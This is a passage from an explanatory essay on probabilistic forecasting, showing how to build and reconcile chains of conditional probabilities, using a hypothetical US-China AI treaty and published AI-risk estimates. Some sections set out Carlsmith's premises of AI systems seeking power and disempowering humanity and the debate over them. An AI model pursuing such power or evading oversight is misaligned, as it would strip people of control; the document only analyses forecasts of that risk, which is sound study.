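| Verification fails | 280 | 35% | 98 | 182 |
| A major power withdraws | 182 | 20% | 36 | 146 |

The agreement succeeds in about 146 of the 1,000 futures. The expert gets the same answer by inverting each failure and multiplying:

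0.4 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 14.6%

This happens to be close to the 15% she stated directly, though the two numbers often differ by much more.

The four chances of failure add up to 145%, and subtracting that from 100% would give the agreement a meaningless minus 45% chance of success. Her answers are coherent, but she can't add them directly because they are shares of different numbers of futures. The 30%, for example, is a share of 400 futures, and the 20% is a share of 182. As shares of the same 1,000 futures, the failures are 60%, 12%, 9.8% and 3.6%, which add up to 85.4% and leave a 14.6% chance of success.

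The mistake is harder to spot when the failures are unlikely. With four failures, each with a conditional probability of 5%, subtracting their sum from 100% gives 80%, while multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each one gives the correct 81.5%. Someone who has used the shortcut on small risks without noticing the error may also use it on large ones.

The table also shows which failure matters most. If diplomacy halved the chance that governments never negotiate, from 60% to 30%, the derived probability would rise from 14.6% to 25.5%. Halving the chance of withdrawal would raise the derived probability only to 16.4%, because few futures reach the stage where anyone could withdraw.

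Engineers draw a chain of events as an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches at each later success or failure. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure.

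Multiplying the probabilities works only if the expert estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. When she estimates the chance that verification fails, she has to assume that the United States and China have already negotiated and ratified a limit on their largest training runs. Relations between them would probably be much better in that case than they are today. If she answers with today's relations in mind, she might put the four chances of failure at 60%, 50%, 50% and 40%, which gives the agreement only a 6% chance of success because she has counted the same hostility against it four times. The facilitator can reduce this error by describing the condition as a piece of news ("It is 2032, and both countries have just ratified") before asking for each number.

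### Failures that may happen together

Experts often give unconditional probabilities for failures. Suppose the agreement is already in force, and a second expert lists four things that could end it by 2035: the United States withdraws, China withdraws, one of them bars inspectors, or a scandal over a hidden training run causes it to collapse. He gives each a 10% chance and doesn't say how they are related. These numbers limit the chance of avoiding all four failures but don't determine it exactly.

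At least one failure must be at least as likely as the most likely single failure, which is 10%. The chance of success therefore cannot be above 90%, and it reaches 90% only if all four failures happen in exactly the same futures. In the other direction, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the four, which is 40%. It equals 40% if no two failures ever happen together, and any overlap makes it smaller, because the sum counts the shared futures more than once. The chance of success therefore cannot be below 60%. In general,

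1 − (sum of the failures) ≤ chance of success ≤ 1 − (largest failure)

and where the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance of success is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Forecasters often use this figure by default, but independence is a strong assumption about the world, and the figure is near the bottom of the possible range.

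Failures of a treaty are unlikely to be independent, because they have common causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that relations between Washington and Beijing collapse. If they do, each of the four failures has a 55% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 5% chance. Overall, each still has a probability of 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%, as the expert said. If nothing else connects the failures, the chance of avoiding all four is

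0.1 × 0.45⁴ + 0.9 × 0.95⁴ = 73.7%

| How the four failures are related | Chance of avoiding all four |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 60% |
| Independent | 65.6% |
| Linked by a possible collapse in relations | 73.7% |
| All happen together or not at all | 90% |

A shared threat makes success more likely because, although each failure is as likely as before, more of the failures fall in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none. Failures can also tend to exclude one another, which lowers the probability of success towards 60%. Strict inspections, for example, make a hidden training run less likely but may give a government more reason to leave.

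A common cause has the opposite effect on safeguards that back each other up. Suppose a hidden training run escapes detection only if satellites and inspectors both miss it, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, 1% of such runs escape detection, but if the same trick fools both, 10% do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends layering defences so that one can stop what another lets through, but this helps less the more their weaknesses overlap. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) criticises "linear" models of the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, arguing that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make the overall risk higher than it first appears.

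The same limits apply to the 18 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each of which experts thought at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the probability of the most likely risk, dangerous capabilities. If they were independent, it would be about 85% or more, since 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85. The upper limit is 100%, because the 18 probabilities sum to at least 180%.

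Anyone who cites this study for an 85% chance of an AI catastrophe is adding their own assumption that the outcomes are independent. The researchers expect them to be correlated, partly because the definitions overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### Missing failures, recoveries and other routes

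The calculations so far have assumed that the list is complete, but the ministry's list omits agreements that enter into force too late. Its first two nodes cover only agreements that governments never negotiate and agreements that never enter into force. If governments negotiated an agreement in 2034 and brought it into force in 2036, neither failure would occur, but the answer to the ministry's question would still be no. Changing the second node to "does not enter into force by the end of 2035" would fix the problem.

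A list of failures, however carefully worded, omits any that nobody has thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for engineered systems with well-understood components, but a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended environments. The same difficulty partly applies to a treaty on AI, because its success depends on what AI can do by 2035.

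A partial remedy is to add a fifth node for all other failures. If the expert gives these a 10% chance of ending an agreement that has survived the other four, the derived probability falls from 14.6% to 13.1%. The 10% is little more than a guess, but omitting the node assumes that the chance is zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI and similarly divides total existential risk into the risk from outcomes that involve this catastrophe and the risk from those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

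Some failures are reversible. A major power could withdraw in 2033 and return in 2034, and the agreement would still be in force on the question's date. If a quarter of withdrawals end this way, about nine of the 36 futures lost at the last node count as successes, and the derived probability rises to 15.5%. Recovery matters even more in forecasts of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a separate probability to avoiding every permanent outcome after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and humanity would avoid permanent loss in 80% of cases, the risk of permanent loss from that catastrophe is 2%.

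There may also be more than one route to success. Even if the US Senate refused to ratify the agreement, the president might be able to bring it into force by executive agreement. Suppose this happens in 30 of the 120 futures that fail at ratification. Verification could still fail or a party could withdraw, so 30 × 0.65 × 0.8, or about 16, of these futures end in success, and the derived probability rises from 14.6% to 16.1%.

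The omission can be much larger when a forecaster follows only the most obvious route. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes three ways to avoid human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. Transformative AI may never arrive, it may arrive without taking over, or it may take over but be well aligned with human interests and accept correction. With p₁ for its arrival, p₂ for a takeover, and p₃ and p₄ for the two ways in which a takeover could end in doom, the chance of a good outcome is

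(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If all four probabilities were 50%, the three terms would be 50%, 25% and 6.25%, for a total of 81.25%. A forecaster who assumed that success required AI to arrive, take over and turn out well would report 6.25%.

The derived probability of success will be too high if the list omits failures, and too low if it omits recoveries or other routes to success. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. A forecaster who has spent a day listing failures should also spend some time listing ways around them.

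### Risks that recur every year

Experts may find it easier to estimate a risk for one year than for a whole decade. Suppose a military crisis between the United States and China that would end all talks has a 3% chance of happening in any year. The chance of getting through the nine years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035 without one is 0.97⁹, or 76%. The cumulative risk is therefore 24%, slightly less than the 27% that comes from multiplying 3% by nine. Over fifty years, multiplying would give an impossible 150% instead of the correct 78%.

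A constant yearly risk is a convenient simplification. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses it to show that cutting the yearly probability of permanent failure tenfold makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, but describes the assumption as simplistic. The risk that the United States will leave a treaty, for example, probably jumps when a new president takes office. It is better to estimate the risk in such years separately, then multiply the probabilities that the treaty survives each year.

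Forecasters are also unsure what the yearly risk is, and this matters more over longer periods. Suppose the risk of a crisis is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, averaging 3%. The cumulative risk over nine years is 23%, close to the earlier figure. Over fifty years it is 66%, compared with 78% at a constant 3% a year, because fifty years without a crisis are much more likely if the true rate is 1%. Using the average rate for every year ignores what the forecaster would learn from each year without a crisis.

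The probability of a failure node that spans several years depends on when the period begins. If the agreement enters into force at the start of 2032, a 20% chance of withdrawal by the end of 2035 corresponds to about 5.4% a year. If it took effect at the start of 2029, the same yearly risk would apply for seven years, and the chance of withdrawal would be 32%. An expert who expects talks to succeed early should therefore give a higher probability of withdrawal.

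### Carrying ranges through the chain

When an expert gives a range for the probability of a failure, subtracting each end from 100% gives the range for avoiding that failure. For example, if the chance of failure is between 5% and 20%, the chance of avoiding it is between 80% (from the 20% figure) and 95% (from the 5% figure).

Suppose four conditional failures each have a probability of 5% to 20%, so each step has an 80% to 95% chance of success. Multiplying the four low ends of the success range gives 0.8⁴, or 41%, and multiplying the four high ends gives 0.95⁴, or 81%. This range is right only if an expert who is too optimistic or pessimistic about one step is equally so about the rest. If the errors are independent, they partly offset each other. For instance, if every value between 80% and 95% is equally likely at each step, the overall probability of success has a 90% chance of falling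 between roughly 49% and 69%.

Usually, only some of an expert's errors share a cause. An expert who overestimates the goodwill between Washington and Beijing will overestimate the chances of negotiation, ratification and inspection, but her error about the technical side of verification may be unrelated. She can report the wide range as the result of the most extreme assumption, that all the errors are linked, or run a simulation in which only some of them are. In either case, she should say which errors she has linked.

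Long chains also make it hard to be confident of success. To be 90% sure of getting through four equally risky steps, an expert must be 97.4% sure of each, and with ten steps, almost 99% sure. Murray and colleagues note this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, and warn that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence without good reason. They accept that their own risk models partly share the problem, but believe that giving each step a range and simulating the whole chain lets them make some overall claims with high confidence.

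### Why medians do not multiply

A simulation produces a spread of results, and the forecaster has to decide which number to report from it. The mean has a convenient property: if quantities are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Medians have no such rule. Take a chain with two steps, where the chance of passing each is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, independently of the other. Both the mean and the median are 50% for each step. The nine possible results are:

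| | Second step 10% | Second step 50% | Second step 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First step 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First step 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **First step 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

If success requires two steps, and each is independently equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, the four possible overall chances are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, all equally likely. Their mean is 25%, which is 50% × 50%, but their median is only 9%. If either step has a 10% chance, the overall chance cannot be above 10%, even if the other step is certain. The gap between the mean and the median tends to grow with more steps and with wider ranges for each step's probability.

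Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), built a much-debated forecast on this effect. Bates, who works in health economics, wanted the chance that an AI system beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence. He adapted a six-step chain by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and put it to 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The six steps ask whether:

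- people will have strong incentives to build and use such systems;
- aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive;
- nobody will deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task;
- the AI will gain access to inputs that let it do great damage;
- it will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good;
- this will count as an existential catastrophe.

The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, each conditional on the steps before it. Their product is 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% that respondents gave when he asked for the whole risk directly.

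Bates argued that this product hides how widely the answers varied. He ran 5,000 simulations, following a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. In each simulation, he took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. His best estimate was the geometric mean, 1.6%. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

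His arithmetic shows correctly that one low answer can sink a whole chain. But the 1.6% is a poor guide to what someone should bet. In the two-step table, a ticket that pays $100 if both steps succeed is worth $25 to someone who thinks the nine cells equally likely, although most of the cells are below 10%. The few high-risk cases count in proportion to their risk, so the price follows the mean. The mean of Bates' simulations was about 9.6%, six times his headline figure. (It is below 18.7% because he had averaged the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which usually exceeds the plain mean when most answers are high.)

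The simulations draw each answer separately, so they also ignore any correlation between one person's answers. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean rose to about 17.3%. The geometric mean of odds rose much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. His point about the skewed spread therefore still holds, but much of the fall in the mean came from mixing different people's answers. He acknowledges that the method is fragile when the steps are correlated.

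The simulated answers show a spread of opinions, not a spread of possible worlds. If half of them are below 3%, that describes the views of 42 volunteers, recombined at random. Bates accepts that his result depends on how well his respondents' beliefs match reality, and that it covers only one kind of AI catastrophe.

For the ministry's forecast, the expert's best estimate at each node should be her mean. Suppose she thinks the chance of passing ratification is 80% if the US president's party controls the Senate and 40% if it does not, and considers control 60% likely. Her median and "most likely" value are both 80%, but the number to multiply is the mean, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. If control of the Senate also affects the chance of withdrawal, she should calculate the whole chain once for each case and then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

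## Reconciling the calculated probability with the one stated directly

The probability of the agreement on training runs, calculated from the expert's four failure nodes, was 14.6%, almost exactly the 15% she had stated directly. If she had said 30% instead, at least one of the two numbers would be wrong, because both are supposed to be her probability of the same event. The ministry would then need to know how to resolve the discrepancy.

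If the forecaster misread the question when she said 30%, averaging the two probabilities would mix the answers to two different questions. The facilitator should first check for problems that can be settled by asking her, and consider errors of judgement only after ruling those out.

### The order of checks

The facilitator asks the expert what event and date she pictured when she said 30%. She may have pictured any agreement that both countries ratify, regardless of whether verification works or a major power later withdraws. Her own chain gives that a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Her two answers would then nearly agree, but the 30% would not answer the ministry's question. If she had only misread "on 31 December 2035" as "by 31 December 2035", the last node would drop out and the chain would give 18.2%.

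The calculation works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and one or two of the forecaster's may not be. Her 20% for withdrawal, for example, may be her estimate for a typical treaty under current US-China relations. If she lowers it to 10% when the facilitator asks her to suppose that inspectors have been working in both countries for a year, the calculated probability rises to 16.4%.

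An expert may double count a failure when two nodes describe nearly the same event. If China bars inspectors and then leaves the agreement, verification failed before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal should not count as a further failure. The earlier node should get almost all of the probability. Asking the expert to tell a short story about each failure often exposes the overlap, because she tells the same story twice.

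**Missing failures and missing routes.** Adding a failure lowers the derived probability, and adding a route to success raises it. The facilitator should spend as long looking for missing failures as for missing routes. Because the derived probability is the lower one here, she will be tempted to look only for new routes, which would close the gap between it and the probability stated directly.

Any gap that remains after these checks probably comes from errors of judgement. Psychologists have studied several that arise when people break an event into parts or put the parts back together, and they don't all bias estimates in the same direction.

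### How lists change people's estimates

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a list of failures leaves out. They showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. The full version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw it attributed 7.8% of cases to "all other problems".

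For another group, the researchers removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism from the diagram. These had together accounted for 39% of cases, which now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better on a similar test, but they raised the branch only about half as much as they should have.

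An expert who adds an "other failures" node to her chain will therefore probably make it too small, so her derived probability of success will be too high. That error can't explain why the ministry's expert has a derived figure below her direct one. But Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. An expert who lists American and Chinese withdrawal separately may give withdrawal a higher total probability than if she used a single node, which would lower her derived probability of success.

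Tversky and Koehler (1994) suggested in *Support Theory* that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death. The students gave natural causes an average probability of 58%. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three answers totalled 73%.

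The students may have taken the longer list as a hint from the researchers. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Their own number couldn't be a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

In their theory, the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

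s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the "support" for a description, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If the expert's support for the agreement is 3 and her support for failure is 7, she says 30%. If reading about the four ways to fail brings more reasons to mind and raises the support for failure to 12, she says 20%, though she has learned nothing new about the world. The facilitator should therefore ask for the direct probability before showing the expert the list, preferably on another day. The effect was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask about "futures out of 1,000" at each node.

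Dividing an event into parts doesn't always raise the total probability that forecasters give it. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the superforecasters' median probabilities of human extinction by 2100, as Hadshar reports them, were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from causes that humans do not control. These add up to 0.47%, but the median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The forecasters may have allowed for causes not on the list, the figure for pathogens came from a separate survey, and the medians for the parts need not add up to the median for the whole. A facilitator therefore can't assume that a long list of failures has inflated the total by some standard amount.

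### How people misjudge a chain as a whole

The direct answer has an error of its own. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose which of two events to bet on. The events included:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (50%);
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag in which 90% are red (48%);
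- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (52%).

Most people preferred seven successful draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a single even chance. They preferred the even chance to at least one success in seven draws, each with a 10% chance. In both cases they chose the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explain this by anchoring. People start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust enough for the other six. Tversky and Kahneman expected the same error to make people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed and underestimate the chance that a complex system will fail.

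An expert who judges the agreement as a whole may similarly start from her belief that ratification, verification and continued membership are each more likely than not, then adjust down too little, which would make her 30% too high. We can't tell from Bar-Hillel's experiment how much too high, because a preference for 48% over 50% shows the direction of an error but little about its size.

Wyer (1976) studied a problem closer to the ministry's, asking people how likely someone was to have each of two attributes and how likely they were to have both. The estimates for both closely tracked the product of the separate estimates but were systematically higher. But multiplying is correct only if the attributes are unrelated, so anyone who thought they tended to go together was right to give a higher number. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events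 with unique ones, and events that cause one another with events that don't. Its results suggest that people use different strategies for different chains of events, so the size of the error in estimates about marbles may be a poor guide to its size in forecasts about treaties.

| Source of error | Derived probability of success | Direct probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| The list omits failures | Too high | No effect if she answers before seeing the list |
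| The list omits routes to success | Too low | No effect if she answers before seeing the list |
| The list divides failures finely | Usually too low | Usually too low if she has seen the list |
| She judges a long chain at a glance | No effect | Too high |

The calculated 14.6% may be too low because her list made failure too vivid, or the 30% she stated directly may be too high because she underestimated how much four uncertain steps lower the overall probability. The experiments give no general reason to trust one figure over the other.

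### The dispute over long chains in AI risk

Researchers have argued about the same problem for years in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that advanced AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Bates later adapted this chain for his survey. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

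| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems, at a price they can afford | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power with severe effects, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
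| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

In the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable". In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises he now considered more likely. Small increases across several premises would have been enough to produce this change. Raising the probability of each of the first five by a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%, would have roughly doubled the product.

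This sensitivity is part of what worries Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities, because people tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, forget to update each stage's probability on the success of earlier stages, and overlook routes that skip a stage. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

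A 2% forecast can't be refuted by the event happening once, but reluctance to give high probabilities could make a calculated probability much too low. Someone who believes that each of six stages is 95% likely should give the whole chain 74%. If she says 85% for each stage because 95% sounds rash, she gets 38%.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Carlsmith should have calculated the probability of survival, rather than catastrophe, as the product of many steps, because humanity survives only if many things go right. He put the risk above 77%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly prefers to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to underestimate the risk.

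The calculated risk can depend greatly on whether a forecaster lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety. A forecaster who is unsure about everything might give every step 50%. If she lists three steps to catastrophe, the calculated risk is 12.5%. If she lists three steps to safety, the chance of safety is 12.5% and the risk is 87.5%.

Either list skews the estimate when used alone, because every future it omits is counted as the opposite outcome. A list of steps to catastrophe leaves all other futures counted as safe, including those in which AI causes a catastrophe in some other way, while a list of steps to safety leaves all other futures counted as disasters, even if people get by through luck or a late repair. A forecaster can see how much is omitted by writing both lists. In the example, each covers 12.5% of futures, and the other 75% follow neither. She then has to judge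 how those futures end. If she thinks a fifth of them end in catastrophe, her estimate of the risk is 12.5% + 15%, or 27.5%.

However, framing explains only part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Given the first two premises, Carlsmith's other four multiply to about 10%, while Soares put the risk of catastrophe at 95%. To get 95% from four steps, a forecaster has to give each nearly 99%. If she avoided such high numbers and gave each step 90%, she would still get 66%. Carlsmith's two figures of 40% therefore reflect a different view of how hard it is to make AI safe and how well people would respond to early failures.

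Bates' survey also suggests that the bias may be modest. The probability calculated from his respondents' chain was 18.7%, which was lower than the one they stated directly, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by a fifth. However, the same people answered both questions and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

A group of superforecasters later estimated Carlsmith's premises and arrived at 1% overall. They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%. They differed most from Carlsmith on whether humanity would lose power, which they put at 5% and he had put at 40%. Splitting the forecast into premises at least lets both sides see which one to argue about. Carlsmith has written that he has not moved far towards their view.

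Even if the first three premises were certain, the group's probabilities for the last three would multiply to only 0.5%, half its overall figure of 1%. Each forecaster may still have been coherent, because group averages and medians don't generally multiply. The group also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that AI beyond human control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, more than twice the 1%. But the 2.4% covers a broader event and runs to 2200 rather than 2070, so the two figures may not conflict.

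### Repairing the numbers by formula

The simplest conflict is between the probabilities given for an event and its negation. Suppose the ministry's expert gives the agreement a 30% chance of being in force and later, when the facilitator asks, an 80% chance of not being in force. Support theory implies that the two answers should sum to 100%. In the experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, however, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100%.

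Her two probabilities, 30% that the agreement will be in force and 80% that it will not, sum to 110%. The smallest equal adjustment takes five points from each, which gives 25% and 75%. This improves the pair's Brier score whatever happens, but only slightly. In Brier's original two-outcome version, the score falls from 1.13 to 1.125 if the agreement is in force and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it is not. The improvement is guaranteed only for the pair, not for each probability separately. If her 80% was the more careful answer, the best probability for the agreement being in force would have been 20%.

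An analyst can reconcile a calculated probability of 14.6% with a directly stated 30% by averaging their log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. The log-odds are −1.77 and −0.85, and their average of −1.31 converts back to 21%. Giving the calculated probability twice as much weight produces 19%. The same method combines a panel's forecasts when they are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, but two answers from one person usually share more errors than answers from two people.

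In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1979), Lindley, Tversky and Brown proposed a theory for reconciling an expert's inconsistent probabilities. They treat the stated probabilities as imperfect measurements, much as a surveyor might treat three measured angles of a triangle that add up to 181 degrees. In one version, the analyst tries to recover a coherent set of beliefs behind the expert's answers. In the other, the analyst starts with their own probability of the event and uses the expert's answers as evidence. Both versions require the analyst to specify how large the expert's errors usually are and whether those errors are related.

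The weights depend on those assumptions. Suppose the expert typically misstates any probability by 0.5 in log-odds, so that a belief of 30% comes out between 21% and 41%. If her errors at the four nodes are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the derived probability is about 0.46. The chain should then get only slightly more weight than the direct answer, and the combined figure is 21%. If she is equally pessimistic or optimistic at every node, the errors add up to about 0.85. The direct answer should then get nearly three times the weight of the chain, and the combined figure is 25%. Both calculations assume that the error in her direct answer is unrelated to the errors in the chain. Giving the chain double weight would be right only if its typical error were about 30% smaller than that of the direct answer.

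People who favour the chain usually argue that experts are better at simple judgements than at combining many of them. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, reviewed the early research and concluded that dividing a problem up leads to substantially better inferences. However, much of their evidence on probabilities comes from a different task. In one experiment, people saw poker chips drawn from one of two bags, one with 60 red and 40 blue chips and the other with 40 red and 60 blue, and judged which bag the chips came from. Their judgements moved towards the right bag, but more slowly than the evidence justified. Having people judge each piece of evidence separately, then combining those judgements with a formula, can correct this.

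That experiment included nothing like a list of failures that may be incomplete or may count the same hostility twice. Fischer and colleagues also admit that nobody could say whether, or by how much, such aids had improved real decisions. Kelly worked for a company in the Pentagon programme that was developing these aids.

Coherence can also help an analyst weight the members of a panel. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked people logically related questions, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues reported that making intelligence analysts' answers coherent and then averaging them across analysts cut the mean error by 61%, though some of that gain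 came from the averaging.

The researchers in both cases could check the answers, but nobody can yet check a forecast about a treaty in 2035. An expert who knows that the ministry rewards coherence can also easily work out 14.6% on a calculator and give it as her direct answer, in which case the ministry loses the second opinion it wanted from her.

### Taking the conflict back to the expert

A formula can produce 21%, but it can't say what the expert got wrong. The facilitator should therefore show her what her 30% implies for each node. It helps to state the nodes as chances of getting through:

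| Step | Her answer | Needed for 30% if only this step changes | One way to reach 30% by changing every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate an agreement | 40% | 82% | 55% |
| The states that matter ratify it | 70% | Impossible | 80% |
| Verification works | 65% | Impossible | 78% |
| No major power withdraws | 80% | Impossible | 87% |

The expert can't reconcile her answers by changing only her estimate for ratification, verification or withdrawal, because even certainty at any one of those steps would leave the calculated probability below the 30% she stated directly. Either she thinks negotiations are far more likely than she said, or she has been too pessimistic at several steps, or the 30% is too high. The facilitator should ask about all three possibilities without suggesting which is right, since she could easily anchor on any new number.

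Suppose the expert says that 82% is absurd. She realises that when she gave her direct answer, she was imagining a serious AI accident that forces both governments to negotiate, a possibility she had forgotten when she estimated the chance of negotiations. She raises that chance from 40% to 50% and leaves the other steps alone, which brings the derived probability to 18.2%. Reviewing the chain, she decides that she had also treated the later steps as almost certain when she said 30%, and she accepts 18% as her answer to both questions.

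Some experts will still hold two different numbers after an hour of trying to reconcile them. If the ministry needs a single figure for a calculation, it can average the two in log-odds and label the result as the analyst's figure, since the expert never stated it.

In either case, the ministry should publish the original 14.6% and 30% beside the final number, with the node probabilities and the reason for each change. A reader who sees only 18% can't tell that the expert once answered 30%, or that the final figure depends on how likely she thinks a serious accident is. Keeping both originals also lets researchers check, once enough such questions have resolved, whether experts' calculated probabilities or their direct answers are more accurate.

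## Checking calibration when most questions are unresolved

The ministry must decide well before 31 December 2035 how far to trust its panel. It can examine the panel members' records on questions that have already resolved, and other forecasters' records on politics and AI. Both kinds of evidence are weaker than they first appear.

### Drawing and reading a calibration table

Suppose a panel member forecast 200 political events in a past tournament, and all 200 questions have closed. To check her calibration, an analyst takes one forecast per question, made a fixed time before the deadline so that last-minute updates don't make her calibration look better than it was. He groups the forecasts by the probability she gave and counts how many events in each group happened. He should choose the groups before he sees the outcomes, because moving a boundary afterwards can hide a large error.

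| Probability she gave | Average in the group | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| 11–30% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 14 | 28% |
| 31–69% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 19 | 48% |
| 70–89% | 80% | 50 | 40 | 34 | 68% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 20 | 19 | 16 | 80% |

Events she thought 80% likely happened 68% of the time, and events she thought 20% likely happened 28% of the time. Her probabilities are too far from 50% in both directions, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. If more events than expected had happened in every group, she would have been underestimating change in general, and the analyst could have shifted all her probabilities upwards.

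The analyst also has to check how easily luck could explain each gap. If the forecaster were calibrated, there would be about a 3% chance that 34 or fewer of the 50 events she put at 80% would happen, and about a 2% chance that 16 or fewer of the 20 she put at 95% would. Her high probabilities therefore seem too high. The evidence that her 20% forecasts are too low is weaker, because a calibrated forecaster would have about an 11% chance of seeing 14 or more of those 50 events happen.

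### How little forty forecasts prove

Her forecasts of 5% look perfect, since two of the 40 events happened. But suppose that events of this kind really happen 10% of the time. The chance that two or fewer of the 40 happen is then

0.9⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹ + 780 × 0.1² × 0.9³⁸ = 22%

where the three terms are the chances of no events, one event and two events. (There are 780 ways to choose two events from 40.) So an expert who understates these risks by half has better than a one in five chance of producing a table that looks this good. If she had made 200 such forecasts and ten of the events had happened, the same calculation would give less than 1%.

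Forty questions may also provide much less evidence about her calibration than forty independent ones would. If they are about whether forty different governments will require licences for AI developers, one accident or one American decision could change many of the answers at once. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two outcomes, the forty questions provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

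Comparisons between groups of forecasters have the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

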